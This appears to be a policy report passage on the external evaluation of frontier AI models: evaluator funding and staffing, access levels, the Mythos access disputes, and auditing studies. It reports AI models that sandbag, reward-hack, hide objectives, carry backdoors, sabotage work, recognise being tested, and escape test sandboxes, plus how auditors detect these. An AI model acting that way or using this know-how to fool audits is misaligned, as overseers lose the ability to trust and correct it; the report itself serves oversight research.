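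The gap is likely to widen. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement doesn't say how long the money is meant to last, but if spread over four years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by nearly half. UK AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which matters because running a large model through thousands of long tasks is expensive.

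The EU AI Office's funding falls in between. Transformer put it at €46.5 million, or about $55 million, in 2025. That money has to cover well over 100 legal responsibilities, so the amount left for testing models must be much smaller.

American officials have said for some time that CAISI needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a congressional hearing in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit" from them (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He helped draft a bill that would authorise that much, but it stalled. A narrower bill would authorise $20 million, the most that the spending ceiling in force in July allowed. In November the Associated Press still gave the figure as $10 million.

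The funding gap may already affect results. Transformer looked at OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, and found several weaknesses credited to UK AISI and none to CAISSI. This is weak evidence, since developers decide what to put in their system cards and CAISSI may have shared findings privately. But it is what we would expect if UK AISI has three times CAISSI's staff.

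### Why the numbers stay small

Pay is the obvious reason. UK AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The EU AI Office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, very lightly taxed. Technical workers at the top AI companies can easily get seven-figure packages, according to Transformer. Hiring ten of them at $1 million each would use up CAISSI's entire $10 million, leaving nothing for computers.

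Some people accept the lower pay anyway. The New York Times reports that many of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers, and that some call the job a government "tour of duty". This helps with recruitment, but people on a tour of duty presumably expect to leave, and the institute then has to find others willing to work for less.

Pay can't be the whole explanation, because UK AISI hired much faster than the EU AI Office even though both pay far below industry. UK AISI reached about 250 people in less than two years. The AI Office, which opened in 2024 with a law to enforce, had half as many in September 2025. UK AISI did pay more, and it started with £100 million, over twice the AI Office's budget. But their hiring rules were also very different. The Commission hires only EU citizens, tries to keep a balance among 27 nationalities, and takes several months over each appointment.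 Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. For technical roles, UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas.

UK AISI had to negotiate for some of this freedom. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute went to the regulator of civil service hiring in 2024 because the people it wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their fields and had their own expectations of how an employer would approach them. Wallich says the institute then piloted "Class Approvals", which let it hire faster while keeping interviews and oversight. Wallich also thinks some well-meant civil service practices work badly for this kind of job. Name-blind recruitment, for example, can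 make it harder to recognise someone with a rare technical skill, perhaps because a specialist's published work is often the best evidence of that skill.

Security clearance causes a narrower problem. Not every job at UK AISI requires vetting, so the rules don't stop it from hiring foreigners. But vetting is slow, and Wallich says it can prevent experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. Their absence is likely to matter most in work on biological weapons and cyberattacks, where evidence is most sensitive and experts are already few.

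At CAISSI the bigger difficulty has been keeping people, especially leaders. In February 2025, when CAISSI was still the US AI Safety Institute, probationary staff at its parent agency expected to lose their jobs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Such cuts hit new organisations hardest because so many of their staff are recent hires. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the centre still had no permanent director. An expert who also had an offer from a developer would have good reason to wonder whether a job at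 CAISSI would last.

In July 2026 a new British government disbanded the department that UK AISI belonged to. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warning that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". The extra £120 million suggests that ministers did not mean to weaken the institute, but a change of department can still slow hiring.

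A lot of recruitment in this field only moves people around within it. One of the AI Office's early safety hires came from UK AISI, and in 2025 at least two people went from the AI Office to UK AISI. Such a move can put someone in a more useful job, but it doesn't add anyone to the total. Hiring from AI developers does bring in more people. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to work at OpenAI. But these recruits may have to stay away from their former employer's models for a while, and they can go back to that employer. Training newcomers avoids both problems but takes longer. Wallich now manages one such programme, the Astra Fellowship, at the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit.

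Independent evaluators also have trouble planning ahead. They depend on philanthropy and on payments from developers, who mostly take part by choice. An organisation that may have no contract in six months can't safely hire ten people now. Longer grants help. SecureBio reports in its review of 2025 that a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving lets it hire and plan further ahead.

Rules that require outside evaluation would make demand steadier, but the shortage of assessors weakens such rules too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to independent evaluations only if they can find qualified assessors. A company that can't find any can skip the evaluation, and then nobody pays for the work that would have trained more assessors.

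### Where they work

Nearly all of the known capacity is in Britain and the United States. The eight evaluation groups that founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards were all in those two countries. UK AISI and Apollo together have roughly half or more of the people who test models at the organisations in the table. Britain's true share is lower, because most of the independent organisations without a figure are American.

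Because testers are concentrated in London, Washington and San Francisco, governments elsewhere, such as Kenya's or Australia's, must mostly rely on what those testers choose to publish to know whether a model is safe. Even the European Union, which has the strongest legal powers over these companies, has perhaps only 20 to 40 people who could carry out the tests.

The largest unknown is how many people do this work in China, whose best models count as frontier systems. UK AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Outsiders anywhere can test these open-weight models, but only after release.

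Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release. But they noted that the Shanghai AI Lab mentions third-party auditing in its risk framework, which they took as a sign that Chinese institutions may not object to the idea. Foreign auditors could do little to help, because Chinese law restricts the transfer of important data abroad, American rules restrict dealings with China, and an auditor who doesn't speak the language would struggle to judge a company's safety culture. China could have a sizeable testing workforce that Western researchers don't know about. If it does, the worldwide total is higher than 220 to 680, but anyone outside China would find it hard to get those people's help.

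## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

The few hundred people who test frontier models from outside the companies can examine only what a developer lets them. This is usually called access, but the term is too loose to be much use by itself, because it covers both an evaluator who has a chat window for two months and one who has the full weights for an afternoon.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator gets. Because the paper focuses on tests for dangerous capabilities, it leaves out the board minutes and staff interviews that Brundage and colleagues want for an audit of a whole company.

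### What an evaluator can do with the model

An evaluator without early access can test only the public product, after launch, when any warning comes too late to affect the release. The product's filters hide part of what the model can do, and request limits may prevent the evaluator from collecting enough answers to draw a conclusion.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model text and reads its replies. Charnock and colleagues count several extras as black-box too. The developer can show the evaluator the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. It can switch off the filters, or supply copies of the model saved at different points in training. It can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. When an ordinary model declines to explain how to grow a virus, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the model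 lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. A helpful-only version mostly removes that doubt.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as log-probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. A black-box evaluator sees only the pick. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance. But an evaluator who can submit that answer and see the log-probability of each token can add them up to get the log-probability of the whole answer, so a single query can reveal a rare risk. The calculation gets harder when the model reasons at length first, because the answer then depends on which line of reasoning it took.

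Evaluators with grey-box access may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. This can reveal abilities that safety training had hidden but not removed. They may see how each filter responded to a request, so a red-teamer knows which one to attack.

White-box access covers everything inside the system. The evaluator can read and change the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The evaluator can also see the gradients, which show how small changes to the model's internal numbers would change its output. White-box access also allows the evaluator to fine-tune the model for any objective and test the filters separately from the model.

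These labels are not standard. Charnock and colleagues count access to the chain of thought as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, but Brundage and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with helpful-only models, source code, logs and training details. A company that reports giving testers grey-box access therefore tells readers little unless it also lists what the testers had.

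### Information and time

The supporting material in Charnock and colleagues' scheme covers the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. The developer can disclose a little or a lot about each. For training data, it might name only the topics it excluded, or it might let evaluators run controlled searches of the dataset.

Access to the company's test results also varies. At the low end, evaluators get only the company's word. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but relying on it requires trusting OpenAI. At the high end, evaluators get full reports and transcripts, and can judge for themselves whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

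Information about deployment is less sensitive and often just as useful. It includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and the tools the model can use. An evaluator who can't see the system prompt may conclude that the model is unable to answer a question when it has been instructed not to.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to build new tests or re-run those that failed.

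More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. Access to log-probabilities, for instance, saves time because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But a developer that hands over thousands of pages with three days to go has disclosed little, because the evaluator can't read them all in time. Some problems also need a particular kind of access. For example, an evaluator who can only send text and read replies will probably miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger), even with the full training data.

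### The Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives. Each level includes everything in the one below it. Access Levels are separate from the AI Assurance Levels described earlier, which describe how much confidence a finished audit deserves.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, chain of thought, helpful-only version, copies from during training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, filter responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters |
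| Training data | Excluded sources, risky topics included, subjects covered in safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents, and how the company selected them |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Settings for tools and for running the model | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Company's own tests | Brief statements about results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
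| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and performance of the filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

AL1 is quite demanding, although the paper's summary describes it as black-box access with minimal information. It includes information about the design of a company's filters and 20 working days of access, and few evaluators have ever had that long. Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the least a developer can offer under the EU code, and think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for companies today. They knew of no case in which outsiders had white-box access to a closed model, or more than 20 working days with one.

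The paper relies on public documents, so some private arrangements may give evaluators more access than it describes. It also allows companies to mix levels, for instance by giving AL2 access to the model with AL1 information. That flexibility is sensible, but a single number can then hide the weakest part of an arrangement, which in practice is usually the time evaluators are given.

### What evaluators have received

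As of January 2026, outside evaluators who received a model before launch rarely had it more than a few weeks ahead. Brundage and colleagues found that a few testers had more access than a customer would. These were UK AISI and its American counterpart, in their work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR and Apollo Research, in pilots with developers. As far as the authors knew, the most that any of these testers had received was access through an interface, some chains of thought, helpful-only versions, a few internal documents, company attestations and a single staff interview. Some of the pilots that revealed chains of thought showed testers a fixed set of examples, not the reasoning behind each answer to their own questions.

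OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes more recent practice. Astra, released on 3 September, was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The case for giving outsiders generous access was probably stronger for this launch than for any other. The table compares this launch with a case from 2025.

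| Tester | Model | Time | What the tester had |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | A week or less | Access before release |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Three days | A near-final version, with chain of thought for two of the days |
| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | "Limited", no figure | Chain of thought |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | No figure | A pre-release version and a helpful-only one, both with filters off, and two versions with safeguards |
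| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | No figure | Enough to run three sets of hacking tests |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra | No figure | A version with safeguards on |
| Four unnamed red-team companies | GPT-6 Astra | No figure | Grey-box access showing which stage of the safeguards blocked a request |

Evaluators had better access to the model itself than was typical in January. Two testers could read the chain of thought, one had a helpful-only version, and the red-team companies had a feature that belongs to AL2. But evaluators did not get more time. Apollo had three days, which is less than a sixth of the AL1 minimum and no longer than evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier.

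The testers thought the time was too short. UK AISI could not complete its tests of whether Astra evades monitoring while working as an agent, and said the limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but Astra's reasoning often referred to the possibility that it was being tested. Because of this and the short window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Apollo also had no access to the chain of thought of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 when comparing how often the models recognised that they were being tested.

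OpenAI's own red-teamers had much more access. They could see Astra's chain of thought and the internal policies behind its safeguards, which OpenAI says gave them a significant advantage in finding weaknesses. One part of their automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing that Astra itself needed. A GPU is the kind of chip that runs these models, so this equals one chip running for nearly 23 years. OpenAI doesn't say how much computing the outside testers used.

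Other developers publish less. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so it is hard to know what they saw or whether they may talk about it. The table is unrepresentative of the industry because it covers a developer that discloses more than most, at a launch where it had unusual reasons to be careful.

### When the test itself goes wrong

Ordinary technical problems can also deprive evaluators of much of their access. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom test models for a living, complain of "crushingly low rate limits", meaning caps on how many requests a tester can send in a given time. An evaluator who needs 3,000 samples for one question, and has hundreds of questions, may run out of time. Some faults in the interface appear only after a test has run for hours. Very large models can be so slow that the connection times out before the answer arrives.

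The model may change during the test. A developer may update it halfway through, which makes the earlier results useless. A provider may also switch to a weaker model or a compressed copy without telling anyone when its computers are overloaded. A project called stampr-AI tries to detect such switches from outside by checking whether a model's "fingerprint" has changed, but this work is at an early stage.

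UK AISI plans to monitor models during cyber tests by reading summaries of their reasoning. In its tests of Astra on long simulated attacks, up to 80% of those summaries were missing from the ordinary user interface's output.

The configuration problem that spoiled UK AISI's final check of GPT-5.5's safeguards also limited what outsiders could verify. OpenAI said that its own outside red-teaming had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. Nobody seems to have intended this. A longer test period would have left time to send a corrected version, and OpenAI could also have delayed the launch.

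Developers often decline to promise that they won't train on the questions evaluators send. Training on those questions could make the same test unreliable for later models. This is a matter of policy, so a developer could fix it by adding a sentence to a contract.

Some tests require ordinary customer access, without higher limits or special interfaces. To check whether a company notices someone spreading a harmful project over several accounts, the tester has to look like any other customer. The tester still needs a promise that the company won't ban or sue them for running the test.

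### The disputes over Mythos

Developers also decide who gets access at all, and in 2026 this became a diplomatic issue. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to make it generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. Its main worry was cyberattacks. It limited the model to a defensive programme called Project Glasswing, with 12 American technology companies at its core and about 40 other organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

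UK AISI tested Mythos Preview that month. It was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. European Union bodies had no comparable access. POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model.

Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the EU's AI Act, said the EU was left out because Anthropic had not put the model on the market, which would have triggered binding duties. The Decoder instead blamed Europe's lack of a body with UK AISI's technical staff and industry contacts. It doubted that Anthropic was unwilling to cooperate, since the company had signed the EU's code of practice. The Decoder's explanation fits the staff numbers better. Caroli's is less certain because, under EU guidelines, a company's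 internal use of a model can count as putting it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice. In June it agreed in principle to let ENISA test the next version, Mythos 5. That month the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and its more heavily safeguarded twin, Fable 5, cutting off foreign users. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and related ITPro coverage, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to settle the matter.

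Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given it to UK AISI beforehand, although comparable American organisations did get it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that no developer had ever kept a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro says only that this was a first for Anthropic, which is a safer claim because Meta and xAI have been inconsistent about outside testing.

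The institute could still have tested the public version after launch. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. But those are the areas where a government tester most needs to see the model without the extra safeguards.

Anthropic has not explained its decision. British officials reportedly fear that American companies are turning protectionist to align with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expects more such decisions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. The June restrictions make government pressure plausible, but nobody has shown that it caused this decision.

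The British government did not criticise Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI still worked closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release. That test is fair evidence that at least some American developers still gave Britain access. It also supports Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who complained that an institute dependent on developers volunteering their models "has no teeth". OpenAI and Anthropic released comparable models in the same week, and the institute could test only the one whose maker chose to share it.

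ENISA got access to Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. At about the same time, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency was also testing Mythos 5, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. That was five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, and Mythos 5.1 had already replaced the version ENISA received. The Commission had gained enforcement powers over such models on 2 August and had said it would seek access if necessary. It has not said whether these powers or the political pressure led to ENISA's access.

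Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. ENISA began its work on both models after their release, so that work, unlike UK AISI's tests of Astra, could not have informed the decision to launch.

### Why developers limit access

Anthropic's silence about Mythos 5.1 is unhelpful, but developers have given general reasons for limiting access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, wants evaluators to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with particular protection for training data and weights. It argues that evaluators repeating a company's tests need a near-identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, while those reviewing the company's reasoning mainly need documents. The Forum thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough for evaluators who use their own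 methods, and that a version with less safety training "may potentially be helpful".

Charnock and colleagues include that version in their lowest level, so they disagree with the Forum. The Forum's principle works well when everyone knows in advance what a test requires. But an evaluator looking for something the company overlooked often can't know what the test will require, and the company is badly placed to judge.

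The worry about theft has a technical basis. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and someone with activations and gradients might recover some of the weights. The proposed remedy is structured access, which lets evaluators use selected grey-box and white-box tools through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers can also make accounts expire automatically, log every action, or require evaluators to read the most sensitive documents on site. Banks and drug companies already let outsiders inspect them under similar rules. More advanced methods, such as the sealed hardware in Google DeepMind's double-blind test, still have practical problems, and some require everyone involved to be online at once.

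These measures protect files better than know-how. An evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models will still know it when working with a competitor. Developers can use confidentiality agreements and divide the work so that nobody sees everything. But with so few evaluators, the same people will often test several rivals, and dividing the work requires more evaluators.

Misuse is a separate concern. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, and anyone could use a leaked list of working jailbreaks. Careless evaluators may be a bigger danger than dishonest ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published a review of incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that should have been isolated from it. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. ITPro has named Irregular as the source of the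 "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Forum's demand that evaluators prove their security before getting privileged access therefore seems reasonable, although small nonprofits will find it expensive to meet.

The last reason is staff time. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, usually in the busiest weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators, and using standard terms such as AEF-1 so that the two sides don't negotiate every test from scratch. They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies already pay for outside assessments that no law requires. That doesn't follow, because companies that volunteer for a few days of mostly black-box testing have shown only that they find that much access worthwhile.

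Secrecy and the risk of misuse are good reasons to be careful about how deeply evaluators can look. They are a weaker explanation for why Apollo had three days, since it could have kept the same controlled access for another three weeks with little extra risk. The launch schedule is the more likely cause. A model may change so much in its last 20 working days that early results no longer apply, but developers could let evaluators build and debug their tests on an earlier copy, then re-run them on the final one.

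## How access and time change what auditors find

Most people who call for better access assume that auditors find more when they have more time and deeper access. Researchers have tested this several times by planting faults in models, giving the models to people or programs that don't know what the faults are, and counting how many these auditors find with different tools.

A skilled team with little access can find faults that show up in a model's ordinary behaviour, but does much worse when someone has trained the model to hide them. Some kinds of deeper access then help, and so far training the model further and reading its training data have helped more reliably than looking at its internals.

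### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors cannot evaluate a model rigorously just by querying it and observing its outputs, an argument that later papers on access keep citing. As far as the public knew, outside audits of leading models were then mostly black-box. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the results depend on those guesses. Without further assumptions, testing a finite number of inputs cannot guarantee how the model will behave on the rest. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

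Casper and colleagues think deeper access helps auditors in several ways. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards failure, which is faster than trying changes blindly. Fine-tuning can expose hidden abilities, and documents and training data help the auditor decide where to look.

They also hope that auditors who study a model's internals could show that a fault is absent. Take a model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. An auditor who can read the model's activations could test whether a classifier can tell from them if the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

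*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice, the methods work on any kind of model, and the developer risks less by allowing them than by granting deeper access. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not sufficient, but it leaves open when an auditor needs more.

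### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then tested whether auditors could find it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

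*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions in the study by Marks and colleagues. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can interpret, could recover the objective. Marks and colleagues also introduced a black-box method in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. They reasoned that a model trained to keep a secret as the assistant might not keep it when writing as the user.

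Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck, and none of them could play again once they knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes getting around this by having AI agents play the same game many times. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the objective in 13% of attempts, and tended to settle on its first guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

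Interpretability and training-data search were key to winning, which supports Casper and colleagues' argument. One agent used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model. But the rise from 13% to 42% came from more searching with the same access. Both rates may also be too high, because Anthropic used this game both to develop and to test the agents.

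### UK AISI's sandbagging game

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly in a test, which can lead a developer to add too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made their auditing game harder by including models that weren't sandbagging but were designed to look suspicious.

The researchers, from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams of three or four people. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, two of which had odd behaviors such as overusing double negatives. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations, but it could not train the models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train them. The table gives the team's stated probability that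 each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one set of hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling every model innocent of sandbagging. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The team's stated probabilities likely exaggerate its confidence, because to win it had to assign a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging.

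Training access exposed Cedar. When the team trained it on a single correct worked example, its scores jumped across several tasks. This is the best support so far for what Casper and colleagues said about fine-tuning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also offers some support. The researchers brought out hidden behaviours by fine-tuning on a small, fixed set of examples, without knowing what triggered the behaviours, but they have yet to compare the method with others.

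The team had access to Oak but not enough time to use it. It had rightly suspected Oak in the first phase. In the second, it had no time to set up training on the hacking tasks, so it trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking and wrongly cleared it. Taylor and colleagues later found that training Oak on one example of a hacking task would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. The team also ran out of time to train Yew, and the training would probably have cleared it.

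Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce false alarms as well as misses. In this game, better access led to one innocent model out of three being cleared. Training can also cause false alarms. Baobab improved by 10 points on science questions after training on one example, and the team wrongly took this as evidence of sandbagging.

The team already had the weights in the first phase, so the game doesn't compare black-box with white-box access. The probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless double negatives in other models, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. The second phase added both time and training access, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

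### When looking inside did not help

In several later tests, auditors did better with black-box methods than with tools that read a model's internals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A second, smaller model then tried to guess the secret. The most effective methods involved writing the first words of a reply, such as "My secret is", and letting the model continue. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. In the third, no method worked well when the auditor asked about the secret directly.

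Interpretability tools improved the guesses too, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, so there is nothing in the activations to find. In an earlier draft, these tools looked much better in one setting because the narrow training data had left unrealistically clear traces in the activations. The advantage shrank once the researchers added ordinary conversations to the training data.

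Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, reported in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
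|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's messages, with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
| The first words of the reply, with the same kind of helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
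| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. For the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Some tools did harm by distracting the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. The agent also sometimes failed to understand good evidence that the tools turned up. A human expert might have used the tools better. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

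Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also found weak results for unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, agents had to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer, and those with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. The part of Casper and colleagues' argument that depends on interpretability therefore has much less support than the part about fine-tuning.

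Auditors may still need more than a chat window. The "black-box" methods that did best involve starting the model's reply, having it write the user's side, or running it without the usual chat format. Cywiński and colleagues note that some of this goes beyond standard access, so an outside evaluator may not be able to do it. A developer could allow all of it without revealing the weights, which makes it look like an easy way to improve evaluators' access.

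Queries alone can be enough to audit much simpler systems. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Using only the models' predictions, GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Giving it the weights of two neural networks barely improved its descriptions of them, which captured 95.1% of the variation in their predictions with the weights and 94.7% without. But these models take only 25 pieces of information about a patient, so Casper and colleagues' main objection, that there are too many possible inputs to explore, hardly applies. Nobody had trained the models to hide anything, either.

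### Knowing what to look for

An auditor who knows roughly what is wrong can find more with the same access. Lamerton and Roger trained small open-weight models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. They tried five ways of questioning the models, with 30 attempts each, and varied what the auditor knew. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured detected nothing, even when they knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in five of 30 attempts, and several methods still found nothing.

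Access to the training data worked better. A cheap AI monitor rated how concerning 100 random training conversations were, and it picked out planted ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. At that share, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 96% chance of including at least one planted example. By contrast, an auditor questioning the finished model has to guess the right politician and the right kind of user at the same time.

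Casper and colleagues were right that information about training can matter as much as access to the model. But checking a random sample of the training data might work less well for a frontier model. Lamerton and Roger cite evidence that about 250 planted documents can be enough to give a model a backdoor. If those were among 100 million documents, a random sample of 100 would have a 0.025% chance of including one. The auditor would need a way to search the whole collection and some idea of what to search for.

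If the model isn't hiding anything, one skilled auditor can succeed quickly without looking at its internals. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, identified all five correctly within two hours.

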